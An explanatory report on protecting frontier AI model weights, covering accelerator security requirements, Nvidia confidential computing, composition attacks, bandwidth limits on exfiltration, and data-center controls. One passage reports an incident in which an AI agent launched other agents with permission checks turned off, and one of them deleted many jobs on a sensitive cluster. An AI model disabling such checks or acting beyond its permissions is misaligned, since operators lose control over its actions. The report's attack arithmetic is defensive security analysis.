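Chipmakers decide which security circuits go into an accelerator, usually years before a customer can use it. Since May 2024, AI developers and the security specialists who advise them have published increasingly detailed descriptions of the circuits they want. Nvidia's GPUs now have some of these, such as encryption on the links between GPUs, but Nvidia announced Blackwell, which introduced that encryption, before any of the descriptions came out. The hardest requests, including protection against someone who opens the chip, have not yet been met.

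### Encrypting weights for particular GPUs

OpenAI published its requests on 3 May 2024 in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can keep its most valuable key offline in a guarded vault. OpenAI explained that it could not do the same with weights, because users and researchers need them online. It wanted accelerators with three properties:

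- A customer can check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and unaltered.
- The weights stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, so an intruder on the host or in the storage system gets only ciphertext.
- Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so a developer can encrypt weights for one GPU or a group of them.

A developer could use these identities by encrypting the weight file once, then encrypting the file's key separately for each authorized GPU. At about 100 bytes per encrypted key, 10,000 GPUs would add only about a megabyte to a file of a terabyte or more. A thief who copied the file would still need the private key inside one of those GPUs to decrypt the weights. OpenAI also wanted users' prompts to be sent encrypted to the specific GPUs that answer them.

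The H100's confidential mode, which Nvidia had declared ready for production a week earlier, provided only part of this. Each H100 has its own identity and can prove that it is genuine, but the CPU's confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and then encrypts them again for the GPU. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can therefore take the weights before they reach the GPU.

OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs nascent and said large models would need more investment in both hardware and software. It also warned that the CPU versions had "had their share of vulnerabilities" and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless. TEE.fail bore out the concern about CPUs 17 months later.

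RAND's report followed a few weeks after OpenAI's post and set stricter conditions. For SL4 and above, it called for a TEE that resists physical attack, creates and keeps the key to the weights, and runs only audited, signed code. OpenAI had proposed handling physical attacks mainly at the data center, with guards, monitoring and two-person rules, though it also wanted research into systems that wipe data after a break-in. RAND addressed its advice to developers, but only chipmakers can make a GPU package resist attack.

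### Leaving the CPU out of the trusted system

In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a design guide for running a model without exposing its weights or its users' data. It includes no demands of chipmakers, but its designs differ in how much the accelerator has to do.

The least demanding design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. A second design, which the H100 uses, has one protected environment on the CPU and another on the accelerator.

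In the strictest design, only the accelerator can use the decryption key. It either generates the key itself or gets it from a key server that has checked the accelerator's attestation report. The CPU passes along data it cannot decrypt, so the host software needs no protected environment. This design is the closest to what OpenAI had asked for.

The strictest design would also have blocked TEE.fail's attack on GPU attestation, in which the operator forged a report from the CPU and passed on a report from a genuine GPU in another computer. If the key server encrypted its key for the GPU that signed the report, only that GPU could decrypt it. But the accelerator would then have to reject hostile programs itself, because no trusted software on the CPU would be choosing what it runs.

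RAND's condition on keys is also hard to meet with today's CPUs. For many developers, the easiest option would be to keep the key in their cloud provider's key service, but someone who stole the developer's administrator account could then change the access policy and decrypt the weights. RAND's condition in effect requires the key service to run inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers, so the key disappears when the machine shuts down. One workaround is to leave the machine running and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but on current Intel and AMD servers the TEE.fail attack can extract keys from that memory.

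Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not cover training or the connections between accelerators in their paper, though a frontier model developer needs to protect both. They do note that the developer of a dangerous model may want to keep its weights secret from the start of training, even from its own staff, which would require a protected environment large enough to train in.

### The SL5 Task Force's accelerator

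The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, gave much more detail in its March 2026 draft standard. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI developers. Chip suppliers and developers' security chiefs advised it through a separate executive group. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft is therefore good evidence of what security staff at these companies discussed, but weaker evidence of what the companies would pay for.

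This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its accelerator requirements apply to machines that handle the weights of the most sensitive models, which the Task Force would keep on an isolated network.

**Root of trust.** Each accelerator must have protected key storage that the host cannot access, and an identity key that the manufacturer installs in the hardware. The accelerator uses the identity key to sign attestation reports for remote customers. It must also verify other accelerators, without relying on the host, before exchanging data with them. Otherwise a hostile host might add its own device to the group and collect the data the others send it.

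**Memory isolation.** The accelerator must control which parts of its memory the host can read, and even a host administrator with full privileges must not be able to override it. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to a region before decrypting data there, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Otherwise, the host could read unencrypted data.

AI developers have asked for on-chip circuits that encrypt all traffic between accelerators and detect any change to it, whether the link is NVLink, its rival UALink or a custom connection. They also want data to be encrypted when it enters and leaves the accelerator, because link encryption doesn't protect against a host that can read the memory at either end.

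AI developers have asked for accelerators that can prove which code they run. The accelerator must check its own startup and accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the host. It must then check a signature on every program it runs, including individual operations such as matrix multiplication. This goes further than attestation on the H100, which covers the firmware and settings. Developers would also have to keep checking attestation while the system runs and record the results in a log that reveals tampering.

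**Tamper protection.** Chipmakers must protect the compute cores, any memory that holds unencrypted data, and the part that stores the keys. They must also guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because a backdoor in the silicon could bypass every other protection.

Thiergart and colleagues are least specific about tamper protection. They leave the choice of mechanism to each organization's risk assessment and mention erasing sensitive data as one possible response. They do not say how long a package must withstand attack by a well-equipped laboratory. Their list of features for contracts omits encrypted high-bandwidth memory, so a chipmaker could either encrypt that memory or shield it.

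### Approved operations that leak weights together

Signature checks can stop an attacker from running unapproved code, but the attacker might still steal the weights by running approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

Suppose a developer has approved two operations, one that multiplies matrices and another that sends a result to the user. In normal use, the user's input passes through many layers of the model before anything is sent, so the answer does not contain the weights. Now suppose that an attacker controls the host and also poses as a user. The attacker tells the accelerator to multiply a matrix of weights, W, by the identity matrix, I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The multiplication leaves the weights unchanged:

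W × I = W

The attacker then skips the remaining layers and runs the operation that sends the result. That result is the weight matrix itself, and every operation had a valid signature. Repeating this for each matrix would extract the whole model.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defenses. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also leaves the CPU out of the trusted system. The chipmaker would have to add this check. Alternatively, the developer could combine many operations into one program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it does not leak the weights. The developer could do this without the chipmaker's help, but engineers would have to build and check a new program whenever the workload changed. The Task Force lists as an open question whether either method is practical for training,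 running, adjusting and studying models.

Nvidia's confidential virtual machines make a composition attack harder because the driver that issues the commands runs inside the protected environment, which the attacker has to break into first. Confidential Bare Metal relies on the developer's own host software instead, so an intruder who took over that software might be able to attempt the attack.

### Putting the requirements into contracts

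Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to write the accelerator features into purchase contracts as functional requirements before tapeout, while the chipmaker can still add circuits.

A contract also gives the buyer something to enforce. The Task Force's draft builds on a US government catalog of security controls, which tells buyers to specify the functions they need, how strong the protections must be, what evidence the supplier must provide, and how the buyer will decide whether to accept the product. For accelerators, the buyer would test a sample before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that:

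- the host cannot read protected memory
- the attestation reports are valid
- the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

A buyer could run these tests on working hardware. Tamper protection would be harder to put in a contract, because a realistic test would probably destroy the sample and the draft does not define a pass. A chipmaker that promised only "tamper protection" might meet the wording with a seal that shows someone opened the package, but a state that did not mind being discovered could still take the weights.

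The contract's requirements also have to reach the company that designs the chip. A developer that rents GPUs may have a contract only with a cloud company, which would have to pass them on. The draft calls for suppliers to pass requirements on to their subcontractors.

### How Nvidia's chips compare

The Rubin column below describes what Nvidia and journalists have said about the design. Customers may not yet be able to use every feature on every Rubin machine.

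| SL5 requirement | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Nvidia |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Partly: the GPU blocks the host, but depends on a protected environment on the CPU | Partly, for the same reason | Partly: Nvidia includes its Vera CPUs in the protected domain |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not in the production mode for eight GPUs | Yes, across up to eight GPUs | Yes, across the 72 GPUs in a rack |
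| Weights decrypted only inside the accelerator | No, the CPU's protected environment decrypts them first | No, by default | Unclear |
| Verified startup and signed firmware | Yes | Yes | Probably, as in earlier generations |
| Signature checks on every program, and defense against composition attacks | No, software on the CPU controls what runs | No, software on the CPU controls what runs | Unclear |
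| Tamper protection for cores and memory | No | No | None claimed |

Most of these entries are based on Nvidia's own documents. Gu and colleagues describe the confidential mode as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders can't easily verify a "yes" entry. Thiergart and colleagues identify the CPU dependence, the exclusion of physical attacks and the lack of a defense against composition attacks as gaps in current products.

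The biggest improvement between generations is in link encryption. Customers of every kind want to run larger models without losing much speed, so Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to improve the links whether or not frontier developers asked.

### Could the requests have changed the chips?

These documents came too late to have influenced much of the hardware that might appear to follow from them. Nvidia announced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, both before OpenAI's post. Rubin had taped out by August 2025. If it took the usual two to three years from concept to tapeout, Nvidia started work on it by August 2023, at least eight months before OpenAI's post.

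OpenAI's post came out less than 16 months before Rubin's tapeout, when Nvidia had probably settled the architecture but may still have been able to add blocks to the detailed design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published less than three months before tapeout, if not after it, which was almost certainly too late for new circuits. The SL5 draft came out at least six months after tapeout, so Nvidia could not have built Rubin's original circuits to meet it. However, developers may have made the same requests privately earlier, and the Task Force had been consulting chip suppliers before it published.

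The best-documented case of outside involvement is Microsoft's work with Nvidia on the first confidential GPUs. Microsoft researchers helped design Graviton in 2018, the two companies began collaborating around 2020, and Microsoft tested the A100's partial mode with its own customers. Microsoft's published list of requirements is weaker evidence of involvement because it came out in 2022, when the H100's circuits were probably already fixed.

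Even here, it is hard to tell how much influence Microsoft had. The companies describe their cooperation in general terms, and Nvidia's engineers say they requested the H100's features themselves. Microsoft could also contribute years of research, adapt Linux and its own cloud to the GPU, and offer the result to many customers, which an AI developer might not be able to do. Its example suggests that a buyer can help bring a feature to market by doing part of the engineering, but not that demands alone would have the same effect.

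Confidential Bare Metal could look like a response to the developers' documents. Sina dates its launch to 21 October 2026, seven months after the SL5 draft, and Nvidia says it is meant for AI labs and model providers on dedicated machines. It prevents the company that owns the machines from reading the weights, a protection OpenAI asked for in 2024. Seven months could be enough to change software and firmware, and the product runs on chips Nvidia had already designed.

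But nobody has published evidence that any of these documents prompted Nvidia to offer Confidential Bare Metal. Cloud customers' preference for bare-metal servers explains the product at least as well, and Lambda has reported that preference among its largest customers. Confidential Bare Metal also conflicts with an important part of the SL5 draft. Nvidia trusts the developer's host software and administrators in this mode, whereas the Task Force wants the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker takes over the host.

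The unmet requests are tamper protection for the cores and memory, isolation that doesn't depend on the CPU, and a defense against composition attacks. They may be unmet because developers have no influence, or because the chips they influenced haven't had time to arrive. The first fair test of whether the SL5 draft had any influence will be a generation that Nvidia designs after Rubin. A developer could find out sooner by asking Nvidia for a contractual commitment while that design is still open.

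### Buying power, in-house chips and paying customers

OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a role that includes aligning partners' hardware with the company's trusted-computing and cryptographic requirements. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has also called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators, kill switches, and equipment that detects abnormal behavior. The job advertisement shows that OpenAI has a way to make requests of suppliers, but not that any supplier has agreed to them.

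OpenAI can also take its business elsewhere. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle among OpenAI's suppliers. The threat to move an order gives OpenAI some leverage, but each new type of accelerator must also meet OpenAI's security requirements. A supplier that can sell everything it makes also has less reason to accept costly demands. At a Dell conference, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described demand as "utterly parabolic".

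Designing its own chip gives a developer much more control. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom, it said it could build what it had learned from developing models into the hardware. It began hiring the team for its Jalapeño chip around mid-2024, just after it published its security requests, so it could have included them from the start without persuading Nvidia. OpenAI has promoted the chip mainly for its speed and cost, and its announcements do not make clear whether it protects model weights from the host. If it does not, the main obstacle for that chip was probably cost or time, because OpenAI controlled the design.

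Google develops frontier models and designs its own TPUs, yet TPUs had no confidential mode in October 2025. A Google representative told elsiejang1 that more demand might change the roadmap. Designing its own chips does not ensure that a company will add such a mode if it has more urgent uses for its engineers and chip area.

Companies outside AI development give chipmakers another reason to build these features. Banks want to search for fraud across their combined records without showing one another their customers' data, and hospitals and drug developers want to study pooled patient records. In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, Nvidia pitches the technology to healthcare, financial services and governments that want control over their own AI. Isolation, attestation and encrypted transfers protect a bank's records as well as a developer's model weights.

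This demand explains the single-GPU H100 services well, since they suited mid-sized models working on private records. The demand has continued to grow. In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to its existing Model Vault service to stop both itself and the cloud company from seeing customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish the code that runs the service so that auditors can check that it doesn't store or leak data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had recommended open or shared code for the same reason. According to Nvidia, Apple's use of Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud is also meant to protect users' privacy.

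Commercial demand could also push chipmakers to add tamper protection, which developers have asked for but not yet received. Google sells its Gemini 3.0 model in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs that run on customers' own premises. Nvidia presents confidential computing as the protection for both the model and the customer's data, but the customer has the machine and can open it at any time. As more developers sell valuable models this way, they will have a financial reason to pay for chip packages that resist tampering by the customer.

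## What developers rely on in the meantime

While they wait for better chips, developers protect their weights with software rules, restricted networks, approval procedures and guards. They assume the weights are readable somewhere, so they use these controls to try to stop an attacker from reaching the readable copies or taking them.

A single hardware feature can't replace these controls yet, as Anthropic's mix of chips shows. According to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners*, the company runs its Claude models on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In early 2026, only the Nvidia GPUs appeared to have on-chip confidential computing. Besides serving customers, developers also use the weights in training, which changes them constantly, and in research, where staff adjust and study them. Each of these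 jobs needs a readable copy.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its candidates for ambitious security research in February 2026 included a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's entire development. In April it started two other projects, a small mock-up of an extremely secure research environment and a method of proving which weights produced a given output.

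### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, which are stricter safeguards for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic highlighted ten of them in its February 2026 risk report.

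Suppose an attacker tries to steal weights by deceiving an employee:

1. A fake login page fails, because the employee signs in with a hardware key that works only on the genuine site.
2. Malware on the employee's laptop should not run, because the laptop executes only approved programs.
3. If the attacker steals a login token anyway, it stops working within an hour for the most powerful accounts. Sensitive systems also reject it from unapproved devices and network locations.
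4. An attacker who breaks into a less sensitive system finds the network divided, so it is harder to move on to the one that holds the weights.
5. Access to the weights needs a second employee's approval.
6. Cloud rules block copies to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, a bandwidth limit slows any other way out, and central monitoring looks for unusual activity.

Each step can fail, but an attacker has to get past most of them. Anthropic excludes several kinds of attacker from this design: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuous access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise that the controls will stop the people best placed to steal the weights.

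Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, listed the same ten controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It expects defense to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and partly because closing off other ways to misuse or copy its models makes stealing the weights more attractive.

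### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Of these controls, the bandwidth limit depends most directly on the size of the weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text, so a connection can be fast enough to carry the answers but too slow to copy out the model. The same limit would not protect a password, which is only a few bytes long and can leave through almost any connection.

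The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. At 10 gigabits per second (1.25 GB per second), a terabyte takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabyte per second, it takes about 12 days. Thirteen minutes is too short for a security team to notice an alarm, investigate it and cut the connection, but 12 days is more than enough if somebody is watching.

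| Outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 2.9 days |

The last column matters because a thief can store each weight less precisely, for example in four bits instead of sixteen, and still have a useful model. A thief can also copy from several sites at once. If ten sites hold the same model and each limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in a little over a day, or in about seven hours with four-bit weights.

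Legitimate traffic slows the theft if the limit covers everything leaving the site. If answers to users take up 60% of a limit of one megabyte per second, the thief can use only the other 40%, and the theft takes 29 days. A token of text is about four bytes, so this limit would allow roughly 250,000 tokens per second, which may be enough for one site but not for a large public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's private reasoning and combining results before anything leaves. They also note that the limit works only when the model is much larger than its necessary output.

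They want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. A limit set in software is weaker, since an intruder who controls the network equipment might raise it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025. By February 2026 it described them as network-level restrictions that make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but it did not give a speed.

The bandwidth limit also makes the other controls more effective. An attacker with a stolen login that lasts an hour could move 4.5 TB at 10 gigabits per second, but only 3.6 GB at one megabyte per second.

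### Approved people and approved code

Two-person approval prevents one stolen account or one dishonest employee from being enough to open the store of weights. It does little to stop an employee who already has approval for ordinary work, or two people who cooperate.

AI agents complicate the idea of an insider because they act with the permissions of the employee who starts them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls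 that would very likely have blocked the agents, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. No weights were involved, but the incident is direct evidence that a control can exist without applying where it is needed.

Anthropic's published allow-listing control covers employees' devices, where it blocks malware. The SL5 draft applies the same rule inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines with exclusive direct access to the most sensitive models. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there, and the machines carry only the software they need. An intruder who reaches one of these servers therefore has few tools for copying files and few programs to attack.

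Requiring code to be tested and signed suits a server that runs one model for weeks better than it suits research, where people change their code many times a day. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore let AI models run their experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, in a less restricted part of the same isolated network. Code for an experiment that needs the weights would still have to be tested and signed.

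### Isolated networks and guarded rooms

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside, so a remote attacker needs a person or a tampered device inside. Thiergart and colleagues would use one for training and for the developer's internal use of its most sensitive models. The network could join several sites through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one is not enough to compromise the link. Each Weight Enclave would stay in one building, and staff would move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. They concede in the draft that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centers.

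Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of its mock-up from May to September in favor of broader security improvements. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not publish the measurements. It had not focused on comparable physical security. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting other controls from the project into production.

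The same update added data-center physical security and platform security to Anthropic's goals, because the company is building its own data centers and using more bare-metal servers. Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. Its job notice for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* covers both sites the company owns and sites where it shares a building with others.

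The SL5 draft describes strong physical controls. Entrances would have two doors in sequence so that nobody could slip in behind an authorized person. Only people with the highest level of vetting could enter unescorted, always in pairs. Shielded racks would contain the radio signals that equipment gives off. The developer would examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before using it and periodically afterwards. These checks could reveal an added component or a counterfeit chip, but they would probably miss a change made to the circuits at the factory, or a memory probe like the one in TEE.fail that the attacker had already unplugged.

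### OpenAI and Google

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protecting model weights among the components that twelve companies' policies share. OpenAI and Google have published less detail than Anthropic about their controls, but that does not mean they have fewer.

In June 2024, OpenAI said its staff needed approval from more than one person to reach the storage accounts that held research weights. It said those accounts connected to its systems over private links, and that its research systems could contact only a predefined list of internet addresses. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had gone further, keeping some of its technology on offline computers and checking fingerprints at the doors of certain rooms.

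A list of permitted addresses stops a thief from sending data straight to an unknown server, even slowly enough to stay under a bandwidth limit. If the thief finds a way to send data through a permitted address, the bandwidth limit still caps the speed of the transfer.

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets security targets instead of listing controls. Its 2025 versions recommended security comparable to RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google cannot meet RAND's description of SL4 on its own TPUs by restricting people and networks alone. The chips would also need a confidential mode, which they lacked in October 2025.

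*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security at frontier companies does not match the capabilities of the models they use internally, and that companies and governments urgently need to fix this. Anthropic admits that it can't yet stop state attackers, which supports the first claim.

### When someone else runs the building

A developer can enforce these controls on its own staff and systems, but a cloud company's technicians work under the cloud company's rules.

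| Control | Attackers it stops or slows | Attackers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limit | Remote intruders; insiders copying over the network | Anyone who can carry out a drive or tap the machines |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee; one stolen account | Two people working together; staff who already have access |
| Allow-listed code | Malware and improvised tools | Anyone exploiting a flaw in an approved program |
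| Hardened inference servers | Administrators who misuse remote access; intruders with their passwords | Physical attackers |
| Isolated network | Remote attackers | Insiders; makers of tampered hardware |
| Hardware inspection | Anyone who adds or swaps parts in transit | The chip factory; an operator who removes a device before the inspection |
| Guarded cages | Burglars; technicians acting alone | The company that employs the guards; remote attackers |

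None of the seven measures reliably stops a hostile data-center operator. An operator with physical access can copy weights without going through the bandwidth limit or getting the developer's approval.

This gap led to a public dispute about Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic is probably breaking this commitment because weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have staff who could carry out espionage. Anthropic's policy excludes attacks by sophisticated insiders, so the conclusion depends largely on whether a cloud company's employees count as insiders. The post argues that they plainly do not, because the word means Anthropic's own employees and, at most, its contractors.

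These cloud companies also hold top-secret data for the US government, which, as someone pointed out in the discussion, suggests they can defend well against their own staff. But they handle classified work in separate facilities with cleared personnel, and a developer renting ordinary cloud machines does not automatically get the same protection. Anthropic's February 2026 definition of sophisticated insiders is based on access to systems that process weights, so it could be read to include some cloud staff. That reading would settle the dispute over the wording in Anthropic's favor but would not reduce the risk.

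Cloud companies can reduce the risk by removing their own access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon's Nitro system as an example. Amazon designed it so that its operators cannot log in to customers' machines. Customers would find this claim hard to check themselves, but the security company NCC Group reviewed it in 2023. Even where operators can't log in, they may still be able to duplicate a machine or change its security settings through administrative interfaces.

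### Bridging a protected CPU to an unprotected accelerator

A developer that wants attestation but whose accelerators lack a protected mode can run a protected environment on the CPU in front of them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging. After a key service checks the environment's attestation report and releases the key, the environment decrypts the weights and sends them unencrypted to the accelerator.

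The design has to keep the rest of the server away from the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. In the first, the CPU or hypervisor lets only the processor cores assigned to the protected environment communicate with the accelerator. Memory windows can restrict the traffic further, so that only the accelerator can read the data arriving in its window and only the protected environment can read the results. The second treats an entire virtual machine as the protected environment and attaches the accelerator to it. This is simpler, but any flaw in the virtual machine's operating system threatens the weights.

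Bridging protects the weights in storage and on the way to the server, and it can stop other programs on the server from reading them. The developer still has to trust:

- the hardware or hypervisor that blocks other routes to the accelerator, which in Nitro's case comes from the cloud company itself
- everyone with physical access, because a probe on the connection between CPU and accelerator would read the weights directly
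- the accelerator, which can't prove that its firmware is genuine or that its debugging functions are off.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a secure version of the bridged design would also need encrypted memory, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable debugging. An accelerator with all of these features would have little need for bridging, so the design is most useful against software attacks in a data center whose operator the developer trusts.

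An attacker who controls the machine that builds the program for the protected environment can insert a backdoor, and the program will still pass attestation. Reproducible builds help because the developer and the cloud company can each compile the published source code and check that they get an identical program. The developer must also revoke old versions' access to the decryption key, since an attacker could restart a version with a known flaw and use it to decrypt the weights. For especially dangerous models, the developer can keep the key service offline except while a server is loading the weights.

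### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple got further because it controls both the chip and the server. It announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 with servers built around its own processors, which already had the root of trust and verified startup used in its consumer devices, so it did not have to persuade a supplier to add them.

Apple wanted to protect its users' requests from its own staff, but many of the same measures would protect model weights. It removed remote login and general-purpose debugging tools from the servers, so administrators have no ordinary way to look inside a running machine. It publishes the software for researchers to examine and records the versions in a public log. A phone sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a logged version. The phone encrypts each request with those servers' keys, and a relay run by another company hides who sent it,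 which makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine.

To guard against tampering in the hardware supply chain, Apple photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine and arming a tamper switch. When the machine reaches the data center, Apple's teams check it again while an outside observer watches. These steps would make it harder to hide an implant, but they don't make the processor resistant to a laboratory attack.

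Few AI developers could copy Apple's approach, because Apple chose modest models that fit its own chips. As Apple has expanded, it has come to depend more on other companies. Nvidia reports that Apple now also uses confidential Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, where Apple doesn't make the accelerators or servers or run the data center. Users of those machines rely on Nvidia's attestation and Google's physical security as well as on Apple, and Apple would need Google's cooperation to inspect the machines as it does its own.

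### Weights on the customer's machines

A developer has the least control when it delivers a model to customers who insist on running it themselves. To help with this, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, a draft specification with software and tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed.

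A key service makes the usual attestation checks on the CPU and, if the developer requires it, the GPU. The signed evidence also covers a temporary encryption key for that launch, which the service uses to encrypt the weights' decryption key so that only the measured program can read it. The developer can later withdraw access by refusing to release the key again, but this alone doesn't remove weights from a machine that has already loaded them.

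OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Its public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key service and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them shows only that the software follows its own rules. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the customer's machine to learn whether the hardware checks work there.

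A successful exchange would still not keep out a customer who had extracted a signing key from a chip, as the TEE.fail researchers did. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers readers to the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. A customer with the hardware in its own building has plenty of time to try such an attack, and the developer's bandwidth limits, approval rules and guards do not apply there.

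## Forecasts of accelerators that resist state attackers

Guards, approval rules and bandwidth limits do not stop a hostile data-center operator or a state that has made stealing the model weights a top priority. Stopping them would take accelerators that protect the weights without help from the building or the host computer, and no chipmaker has said when it will sell one. The published dates come from security researchers, and most are for a whole security program, including the chip, that reaches RAND's SL5. Several of the dates are goals, one is a plan that depends on the US government, and few are predictions.

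### Goals and plans

The SL5 Task Force has set the most specific goal. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues say the group wants frontier AI infrastructure to reach nation-state-level security "by 2028/2029", with developers then able to turn that security on within six months of choosing to. The draft gives no odds of success and does not explain how the group picked the years. However, the years fit the group's aim of protecting a lab close to automating AI research, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group, likewise describes the group's purpose as creating the option of SL5 rather than predicting when it will arrive.

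In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said the group wanted the option to exist within three years, by May 2028. She thought the work needed to happen in one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late". Ten months later, the draft's deadline was the end of 2029.

The six-month condition constrains chips more than the choice of year does. Nobody can design, make and install a new accelerator in six months, so the developer would already need machines with the protective circuits in its data centers, bought before it knew whether it would use the protection. If the option existed at the end of 2028 and a developer chose it that day, the weights would be protected by the middle of 2029. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that research on chips with built-in governance functions can't wait until governments want the result, because hardware changes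 take so long.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed a way to pay for some of this work. In a 2025 essay for IFP, a think tank, Nevo called for a national security sprint, coordinated by the White House over "the next 2–3 years". It would:

- license or release anti-tamper technology that US agencies have so far kept to themselves
- fund new accelerator protections through DARPA and the National Science Foundation
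- set up laboratories where government testers attack AI hardware
- build small secure data centers that run models but do not train them, followed by full-size ones costing tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo's proposal is conditional, so the passage of time cannot disprove it. Its two to three years cover only the research, which should reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the point on a nine-step scale at which a component has worked in a realistic test environment. A chipmaker would still have to turn that component into a product. If the sprint had begun in mid-2025, it would have delivered in mid-2027 at the earliest. Two years of chip design and ten months of manufacturing and testing would then bring the first protected accelerators to customers in spring 2030. Starting the chip design before the research finished could save time, as could aiming for a higher readiness level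 during the sprint, which Nevo would prefer.

### Predictions

The best-known estimate comes from RAND (2024), which wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Counted from publication, that is the middle of 2029. The phrasing is loose, and RAND does not show how long any single component would take. It based its recommendations mainly on interviews with 32 experts. The five years cover hardware that holds the weights and only answers queries, physical limits on bandwidth, and completely isolated networks. RAND also doubted that anyone would start without prompting. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues wrote in another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that protecting research secrets from the strongest states might need years of preparation and government support,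 but they did not specify how many years.

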